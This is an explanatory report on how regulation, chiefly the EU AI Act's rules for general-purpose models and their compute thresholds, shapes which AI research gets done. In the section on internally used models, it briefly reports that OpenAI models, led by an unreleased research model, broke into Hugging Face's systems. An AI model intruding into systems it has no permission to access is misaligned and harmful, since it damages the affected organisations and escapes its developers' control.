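# Regulation that steers the direction of AI innovation

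## What it means to steer innovation

Economists distinguish the rate of innovation, meaning the total amount, from its direction, meaning which technologies researchers and firms choose to work on. Governments can change both, and steering is government action meant to change the direction. A tax credit for all AI research raises the rate. A grant programme that funds only research into how AI models work internally shifts the direction, even if total spending stays flat.

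The direction of innovation matters because the same money can produce things of very different value. In *Distorted Innovation*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) compares antibiotics with dietary supplements, two products of innovation that billions of people have taken. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements, although no well-established study has documented that supplements are effective. Acemoglu only partly accepts the common view among economists that the state should support research in general and let the market decide where the effort goes. He argues that companies and scientists are better than officials at trying things out, but that some forces systematically distort their choices, and that a government could measure and correct a few of these distortions without having to guess which invention will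 succeed.

### Rules on use and rules on research

Some rules limit what people may do with a finished AI system. California's BOT Act of 2018, for instance, restricts AI communication about sales or elections unless people learn that an AI is involved. Other rules would limit which models anyone could build and study in the first place. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) examines one such idea, a cap on the size of AI models.

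The line between regulating the use of AI and steering innovation is blurry, because a rule on use changes which research is profitable. A company funds a line of research when it expects the product to earn more than the research costs. If a law bans a use, techniques that mainly serve that use lose value. If a law requires a certain safeguard before a product can be sold, companies have a reason to invent that safeguard.

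The European Union's ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, both prohibits one kind of product and encourages work on safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers selling or using a system for that purpose. It also covers putting a system on the EU market "without reasonable safety measures" against such images, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Even a company that sells a general image generator therefore has a reason to pay for work on filters that it might otherwise have put off. Older rules had a similar effect. Economist Joshua Gans (2024) points out in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that regulation of leaded petrol and of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, stimulated research on substitutes before it stimulated their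 adoption.

A government may choose not to restrict research itself, often because the research is dual use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased crop yields, and to the mass production of more powerful explosives. Bryan and Teodoridis give an example from AI, where the same advances in image recognition make both mass surveillance and self-driving cars possible. Banning only the harmful use preserves the benefits that would be lost by banning the research, but it requires officials to monitor a great many users. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that rules against harmful uses are more likely to conflict with personal liberties, and cites the history of gun control as instructive.

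### The instruments

Governments that want to steer have these tools:

- A ban outlaws a product, a use or a line of research.
- Under prior approval, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it builds or releases a system.
- Threshold duties fall only on developers whose systems pass some measurable line.
- Technical standards set out in detail how to build or test a product, and the law can reward or require following them.
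- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its product has caused.
- Taxes and subsidies make one technology dearer or another cheaper.
- Public research funding pays scientists to work on subjects that the government wants studied.
- Public purchasing uses the state's own buying power to favour products with certain features.
- Export controls forbid or license the sale of goods and know-how to other countries.
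- With an informal request, officials ask a company to do or stop something without a legal order.

Regulation can apply ex ante, before anyone builds or sells the technology, as bans and prior approval do, or ex post, once harm appears, as liability does. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that either approach could in principle align private incentives with the public good, and that the better choice depends on how much the regulator knows at the time. In practice governments mix them. In the early years of nuclear power, the United States subsidised the industry's liability insurance while making it costlier to develop unusual reactor designs.

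Duties that apply above a threshold need something to measure, which can be hard to find, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems and applications. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Nobody can list every task that would count towards a wide range, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute instead, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

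The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For many language models a developer can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk, which brings further duties.

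The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. In one of its examples, a system trained with 10^24 FLOP produces text and is well over the lower threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can only transcribe speech. The Commission also had to choose which computation to count. For the higher threshold, it includes the computation used to make private synthetic training data but lets developers leave out purely diagnostic work such as safety testing. Counting safety tests would have slightly penalized developers for running them.

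### Why a market can pick a poor direction

The most familiar reason to steer innovation is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the choice. A company that improves petrol engines does not pay for the climate damage, so it will do more of that research, relative to research on cleaner engines, than society would want. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a similar problem in AI, where the first firm to release a risky model collects the profits of being first but bears only part of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. Acemoglu's example is automation. Where wages are higher than the cost to society of a person working, a firm gains more than society does by replacing a worker, so research tilts towards replacing workers.

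Profit margins and fashion can also skew research. Acemoglu argues that treatments for late-stage disease earn higher margins than prevention, and cites a melanoma drug that cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. He also suggests that many AI researchers give the most prestige to matching human performance, which favours automation over tools that help people do their jobs.

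*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows in a model that competition sends too many researchers to the problems with the highest returns. Suppose, for illustration, that solving a popular problem is worth 120. One team alone would succeed half the time, and adding a second team raises the chance that somebody succeeds to only 60%. If each team is equally likely to get there first, each can expect 0.3 × 120 = 36. The second team could get a sure 30 from a neglected problem, so it chooses the popular one. But its work there adds only 0.1 × 120 = 12 to what society gets, less than the 30 society would have gained from the neglected problem.

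Lock-in occurs when early investment makes one path hard to leave, even after people learn that another would have been better. The early work improves the product, which attracts customers, whose money pays for more work on the same path. Meanwhile the rival path doesn't improve, and after a few decades it looks inferior, though it may only have been neglected. There were both electric and petrol cars at the start of the twentieth century. Gans notes that scientists had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more before buyers began to switch back to electric ones in any numbers.

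Nuclear power is the standard example, and it also reflects poorly on governments. Heavy-water reactors, which use a rarer form of water, at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the light-water design went into nuclear submarines, private companies followed that investment, and the other designs fell behind. Regulators then made the problem worse. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", which shut out designs that had not yet had the chance to be proven.

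The natural remedy is to put more research into the lagging paths, but in Gans's model it is sometimes better to put more into the leading one, because that technology can improve enough for its benefits to outweigh its harms.

### Why a government can pick a poor one too

Regulators have to make decisions based on what people know at the time. Bryan and Teodoridis found that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, released in 2021 and over 100 pages long, did not contain the terms "large language model" or "generative". Policymakers then worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance. Ignorance about the technology itself can do more damage than ignorance about its uses. A regulator might, for example, cap the size of models in the belief that larger ones are more dangerous. But Bryan and Teodoridis, writing in 2024, saw growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret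 and to align with their users' intentions. If they are right, the cap would block models that are easier to make safe.

Even a regulator with the right goal faces what the Harvard economist Roland Fryer describes as a problem of asymmetric information. Officials often cannot see a developer's true costs or day-to-day behaviour, and the developer knows this and acts accordingly.

Companies also lobby, sometimes for rules against other people's inventions. A Project Syndicate essay that generally favors more government effort to shape AI describes how, in 1955, AT&T persuaded the US telephone regulator to ban a device that reduced noise on the line, on the ground that only AT&T had the right to improve its network. Regulators can be captured through expertise as well as pressure. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, mentions the leading authority on environmental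 lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. When one expert dominates a field, there may be nobody able to tell the regulator that the expert is wrong.

Law is also slow to adapt. EU officials called their 2021 draft "future-proof", according to the Project Syndicate essay, then had to scramble to rewrite it when ChatGPT appeared a year and a half later. The rewritten version may already be becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that the threshold for the most capable models dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The threshold was meant to cover a handful of frontier models, but it would then cover many ordinary ones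 too.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for governments that want to steer a technology. While the technology is young, they could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies and users have adapted to the technology, which locks it in, and control "has become costly and slow".

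Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but leave out his advice on what to do about it. He advised societies to prefer technologies they can back out of. That means keeping several options alive and choosing low fixed costs where the outcome is uncertain, so that little is lost if the choice proves wrong. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and applied them to nuclear power and the space shuttle, among others. This flexibility means giving up the savings that come with scale. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but never explained how to decide who they are.

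*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than it sounds. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a pollutant that chemists already understand, so officials know enough to act early. When the research itself is dangerous, governments have unusual leverage because they pay for much of it and can suspend it, as the United States did with experiments to make lethal flu viruses more transmissible. The article is less hopeful about AI, which it classes as a "weakly defined" technology. The term covers many different activities, so a rule that applies to "AI" will probably catch harmless ones and miss harmful ones. That judgement predates today's language models. A threshold in FLOP is one attempt to avoid the problem of definition by regulating a quantity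 that can be counted.

Gans adds a difficulty that Collingridge's version emphasizes less. If people find out whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it, an early ban also stops them from finding out. It is just as reasonable to worry that waiting for evidence means acting too late. Which worry should take priority depends on facts about the particular technology.

Several kinds of evidence can help show how regulation steers innovation, but each has limits. Arguments identify the considerations that matter but rarely establish how large any of them is. Economic models derive consequences from stated assumptions, which may be false. A historical case can prove that a government redirected research at least once, though it seldom reveals what firms would have done without the rule. Statistical studies try to estimate this by comparing affected firms or countries with unaffected ones,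 but they mostly cover older technology and use patents or investment as proxies for progress. Surveys and interviews give developers' reasons, but the respondents may hope to influence the rules they are describing. Developers' actual behavior is harder to fake, but a company that changes course after a law may have been about to change anyway.

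## How the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models bear on what gets built

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 regulated software according to its use. Software for scoring exams or sorting job applications would carry heavy duties, and most other software would carry few or none. A model that can score exams, write software and hold a conversation has no single use, so it fitted none of the categories. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how lawmakers came to notice this gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of such models. How to regulate them then became one of the most disputed points in the talks between the Parliament, the Commission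 and the member states, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

The compromise kept the rules on uses and added separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They affect research decisions more directly than the rest of the Act does, because they depend on how a company trains a model, what data it uses and whether it publishes the result.

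### Duties on every provider

Article 53 sets out what every provider of a general-purpose model owes. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
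- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Documenting a small model costs about the same as documenting a large one, so the requirement burdens small teams most. It does little to favour one line of research over another, though it penalises developers who kept poor records of their training runs. It also helps companies that build on other people's models, since they no longer have to find out by trial and error what a model cannot do.

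The copyright duty pushes innovation in a clearer direction. EU law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their works mined for data, and a provider must find and respect these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Collecting text from the open web therefore becomes more expensive, because the provider has to pay for filtering and loses some of the text. Licensed, public-domain and synthetic data become cheaper by comparison, and there is demand for good tools that detect opt-outs. The public summary pushes in the same direction, because a newspaper that learns from it that a company trained on its articles is in a better position to demand a licence or sue.

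A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and also publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters) and information on its architecture and use. This gives a company that is undecided about publishing its weights some reason to do so, because it would have less paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. A model loses the exemption if it is classified as posing systemic risk.

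### Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, so a company planning a large enough training run may have to give notice before the run ends. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. The provider can also contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

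Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must meet the obligations in Article 53 and four more in Article 55, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes. Each one makes some research choice more or less attractive.

**Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Safety testing becomes a required expense of selling the model, which increases demand for people and tools that can do it.

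The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, which is the most direct way the Act could steer research towards safer designs. If two training methods give equally capable models, but one model is easier to stop from helping with a cyberattack, this requirement makes that model cheaper to bring to market.

The provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see much of what goes wrong, but one that has published the weights usually learns of an incident from the news.

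The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model. Guarding against theft makes little sense for a model that anyone can download, and a developer can't recall published weights if a safeguard fails.

The requirements for incident reporting, risk mitigation and security make it more expensive to publish the weights of the largest models, while the exemption for open models makes it cheaper to publish those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The law therefore encourages medium-sized open models and discourages very large ones.

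According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million.

### How the Commission counts

In practice, the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 determine who falls under these duties. Their rule of thumb for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP. The draft had put it at 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, so the final figure covers fewer models. A model below that figure can still count if it is general enough.

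Even 10^23 FLOP is a low threshold. The guidelines give eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Models of that size can run on a laptop. As a rough estimate, a hundred chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rent for €2 an hour would reach 10^23 in about a month, for some €140,000. Reaching 10^25 in a month would take ten thousand chips and about €14 million.

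Most European companies adapt other developers' models rather than train their own from scratch, and the guidelines contain a separate test for them. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is significant, which the Commission will generally presume when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

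Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. That is below the line for systemic risk. The developer then spends another 3 × 10^24 on later training, such as fine-tuning on worked examples and rewarding good answers. Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount, and recital 111 of the Act (part of its explanatory preamble) counts work meant to increase a model's capabilities before release, with fine-tuning as one of its examples. So both figures go in:

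8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The presumption applies, even though neither phase would have triggered it alone. If half of the later compute went on purely diagnostic safety testing, which the Commission lets developers leave out, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 and the model would stay below the threshold. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, since it is training but is not meant to make the model more capable. If it counts, a developer close to the threshold has a small incentive to do less of it, which is surely unintended.

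If a different company does the later training, it becomes a provider in its own right, because the 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations it uses exceed a third (about 2.7 × 10^24) of the original 8 × 10^24.

A company that fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is in a much easier position, because its limit is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. Training a new model with 10^23 FLOP would be enough to make it presumptively general-purpose, but a fine-tuning run of that size uses only a third of one per cent of the original model's compute, so the company has no obligations as a model provider. If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original, its limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than thirty times what it used.

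Technology's Legal Edge reports that few current modifications are likely to reach the one-third threshold, as the Commission intended. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". But because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it rises with the size of that model. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its own model has the full set of Article 53 duties. If it uses the same compute to adapt a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it passes the threshold and becomes a provider. If it adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it has no such duties. This rule, taken alone, therefore favours building on the largest model available.

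### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 sets goals but does not specify how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes methods for companies that choose to sign it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

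That chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework describing how it will manage risk over a model's whole life. It looks for systemic risks in each model and must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, offensive cyber capability, and harmful manipulation of people. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If a risk exceeds the limit, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. The remaining commitments cover safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights against theft, a report on each model for the AI Office, prompt notice of serious incidents, record-keeping, and a clear division of responsibility inside the company.

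*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a study that the Commission published, describes how signatories must divide responsibility for risk. They must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. They must also give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power may matter most for the direction of research, because safety researchers in AI companies compete for chips with the teams building the next model.

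The Code leaves some room for safety methods that its drafters didn't anticipate. A recital in the safety chapter recognises that a provider may reach equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and treats such methods as advances that others should consider adopting. Signatories can also do less testing on a model if they can show that it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. But the recital sets out no procedure for approving a new method, and no office gives companies a binding answer on one.

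A company that does not sign the Code must itself show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Following harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a provider a legal presumption that it complies with the duties those standards cover. The Code gives no such presumption, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm.

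The rules allow new methods but favour those that were familiar in 2025. A company with a better test for dangerous capabilities may use it, but it must pay to prove that the test is as good as the familiar one, and the Commission may still disagree. A company that uses the familiar test avoids most of that cost. The effect is similar to that of the old American rule that accepted only proven reactor designs, but milder because alternatives remain lawful.

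### Whether compute is a fair measure of risk

Many critics of these rules object to the training-compute threshold. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for a model's risk. They point out that distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs), fine-tuning and specialised small models can all yield strong abilities while using far less compute to train the model itself. They argue that a law should not favour one technical design over another without a clear reason, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in the outcome, gave the paper support or input, though its argument can be judged on its merits.

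*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the model is the right thing to regulate. A single model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and these uses have almost no risks in common. They share technical features, such as compute and model size, which regulators like because they are easy to measure. But these features are "often poor proxies for the many harms that could arise". Wang and colleagues conclude that rules at the level of the model will be broad and shallow, and that regulators should look at uses and impacts instead.

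The Act uses compute only to decide which providers to scrutinise. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the provider may rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can use, and can move the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A developer knows the compute figure, at least roughly, before training, so duties based on it can start earlier than duties based on capability tests. The objection from Wang and colleagues is strongest for ordinary harms such as discrimination in hiring, which the Act handles through its rules on high-risk uses. It is weaker for the risks in the Code's safety chapter. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a property of the model, and no one will have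 registered that use with a regulator.

That reply depends on the Commission using its powers. Designating models one at a time is slow, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dates from 2023. If it does neither, models will still be classified by that threshold.

The training-compute threshold also affects research. A developer near 10^25 FLOP can stay under it by using training compute more efficiently, by moving computation from training to when the model answers questions, or by training on synthetic data that someone else has already made public, since the compute used to generate that data doesn't count towards the developer's total. Researchers were already pursuing the first two to cut costs. The rule adds a small incentive, and only for developers near the threshold. A company planning a 10^26 FLOP training run has no realistic way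 to get under it.

### Exemptions for research

The Act is meant to leave research alone. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also has an exception for work done before release.

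Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper first circulated in June 2025, argue that researchers can lose this protection by publishing their code and models. Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service, for example using it within a laboratory or passing it to a collaborator, but does not mention placing a model on the market. Under the Act, a model becomes available on the market when somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to post their code and models on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone in Europe can download them. In their view, the upload may therefore count as supply, and if it does, the researcher becomes a provider. Wernick and Meding add that a company's researchers risk triggering the Act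 for a whole project by uploading their work, long before there is any product.

Wernick and Meding discuss several replies, the best of which concerns the words "commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on whether supply is regular, who the supplier is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. A doctoral student who posts a model once looks much more like a hobbyist than a manufacturer. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies, so courts should read "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work. That reading is possible, but no court has adopted it, and it seems a stretch for a university that gives away a model with no service attached. Another reply is that freedom of science is a fundamental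 right in the EU. Wernick and Meding accept this, but think that the legislator has already defined the limits of that protection and overlooked a common practice when doing so.

In practice, the rules for general-purpose models affect researchers less than the argument suggests. Most models published with conference papers do one task, or used far less than 10^23 FLOP, and so are probably outside the rules. A university that releases a larger one under an open licence must provide only a copyright policy and a training summary. But Wernick and Meding point out that if an anxious author adds a licence condition limiting the model to scientific use, it no longer qualifies as open source under the Act, and the documentation duties return. They concede that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement. Their estimate that the Act has a better than even chance of influencing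 research rests on an analogy with the EU's data protection law, which did cause difficulties for medical research. The most likely harm is that university legal departments, faced with unclear rules, advise against publishing.

The Act also requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting, supervised by the authorities, in which a company can develop and test a new system for a limited time under an agreed plan. Sandboxes can include real-world tests. They help most when a company has a new application and cannot tell which rules apply to it, but they are of little use to a laboratory that wants to know whether it may upload a model.

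### Models that never leave the company

The highest-stakes dispute is over whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover such models. The question will matter more as AI companies use their own unreleased models to do AI research.

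The case that the AI Act covers models used internally starts from recital 97, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) paraphrases. A provider that builds a model into its own system, and then sells that system or puts it into service, has placed the model on the market. Purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. A frontier model automatically fails the last condition. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale.

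However, a recital does not bind courts as an article does, and the articles focus on models placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) leaves out development work. Putting a system into service for one's own use means using it in the EU, so a company that keeps its model in California can argue that it has not put the model into service. Much depends on how the recital's word "essential" is read. If an unreleased model writes a large part of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, it is hard to call that work inessential. If the model only runs experiments for a future model, the company has the better argument.

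Until a court or the Commission settles this, a company can reasonably believe that its most capable model is exempt from notification, evaluation and incident reporting as long as it is used only inside the company. That makes it easier to keep strong models internal for longer and to use them to build the next generation, which is the work outsiders see least.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

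The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, wherever the providers are based. Stan notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office as very cooperative up to August. But the requests showed that it now expects companies to have checked themselves against the criteria, written their documentation, appointed a European representative where they need one, and either signed the Code or met its three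 chapters some other way. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. It opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel could be the most useful of these for internal models, since employees are the people who know about them.

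A month earlier the EU had amended the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, as the amending regulation is known, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and its recitals admit that compliance had turned out heavier than expected, partly because technical standards were late. It left the duties of model providers alone. Articles 51 to 55, the fines and the research exemptions in Article 2(6) and 2(8) all stayed as they were. The changes that matter here are around the edges:

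- The Commission no longer approves a code of practice by a formal legal act. It publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code that passes.
- The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions such as law enforcement and regulated products. It may inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.
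- National sandboxes have until 2 August 2027 to open. The AI Office may run one at EU level for the systems that it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.
- The duties for high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The last change means that, until December 2027, a bank that uses a large model to decide who gets a loan does not have the Act's high-risk duties, although the model's developer must already document it and, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, test it for systemic risk. On Wang and colleagues' view that regulation should start with uses, this order is backwards. The change in supervision may also affect who builds what. A company that develops both the model and the product deals with a single authority in Brussels, whereas one that builds a similar product on another company's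 model normally answers to national authorities. If national practice varies much, this gives companies that build both model and product a modest advantage.

### Intended effects and by-products

Some of these effects on research are clearly deliberate. Lawmakers wanted more safety testing and better safeguards at the frontier, which Article 55 requires. They also wanted developers to respect authors' opt-outs. The open-source exemption in Article 53 follows from the Act's recitals, which describe open-source software as contributing to research and innovation. The Commission set the one-third rule to spare developers who modify a model only slightly, and it raised the lower threshold above the one in its draft.

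Other effects look like by-products. Nobody seems to have set out to make the largest existing models the most attractive to adapt, or to make it harder to publish the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Some officials may not regret the latter, since a dangerous model is hard to recall once it is public. The incentive to keep strong models in-house runs against the purpose of the rules. Lawmakers evidently foresaw it, because recital 97 denies the internal-use exception to models with systemic risk, but a recital carries less weight than an article. Protecting authors also helps the largest developers, many of them American, because they can pay for licensed data.

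The text of the law shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The by-products should be largest for companies close to a threshold, such as a European start-up deciding between 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for which a safety team might cost a substantial fraction of what the chips cost. For a company spending hundreds of millions on a single run, meeting the duties is a small share of the total cost, and whether they change its research depends more on what the AI Office demands after reading the company's answers to its requests.

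## Bans, official requests, funding and trade controls

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models make some research more expensive but don't ban any of it. Governments can also outlaw a system, ask a company to stop working on it, pay for an alternative or control where it is sold.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has outlawed a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With some exceptions, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that:

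- manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in a way likely to cause significant harm;
- scores people on their social behaviour or character so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
- predicts whether someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- builds a face-recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
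- infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- uses people's bodily features to infer their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

Police may use live face recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as a search for a missing person.

Most of these bans apply to a particular purpose or place. A company may still develop software that reads emotions from faces, as long as it doesn't sell it to employers or schools for that use. The ban shrinks the market for such software, but the Act's research exemptions protect laboratory work on the technique. The ban on scraping goes further because it rules out a way of getting data. A developer that needs millions of pictures of faces has to license them, generate them or ask people for them, which gives it some reason to look for methods that need fewer.

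The list has included the ban on "nudifier" systems since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A regulator can enforce it fairly easily, because an inspector can ask an image generator for a forbidden picture and check the result. Judging whether a developer took "reasonable" safety measures is harder, but the inspector knows which output the measures should prevent.

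### American proposals to close a path

In the United States, the proposed bans target what a system can do, regardless of how it is used. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligent AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligent AI as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

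An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence more broadly. It included systems that merely match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a regulator could have argued that models already on sale were superintelligent.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The same threshold triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties, which require a developer to notify the Commission and test its model, but not to pause. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing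 a system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

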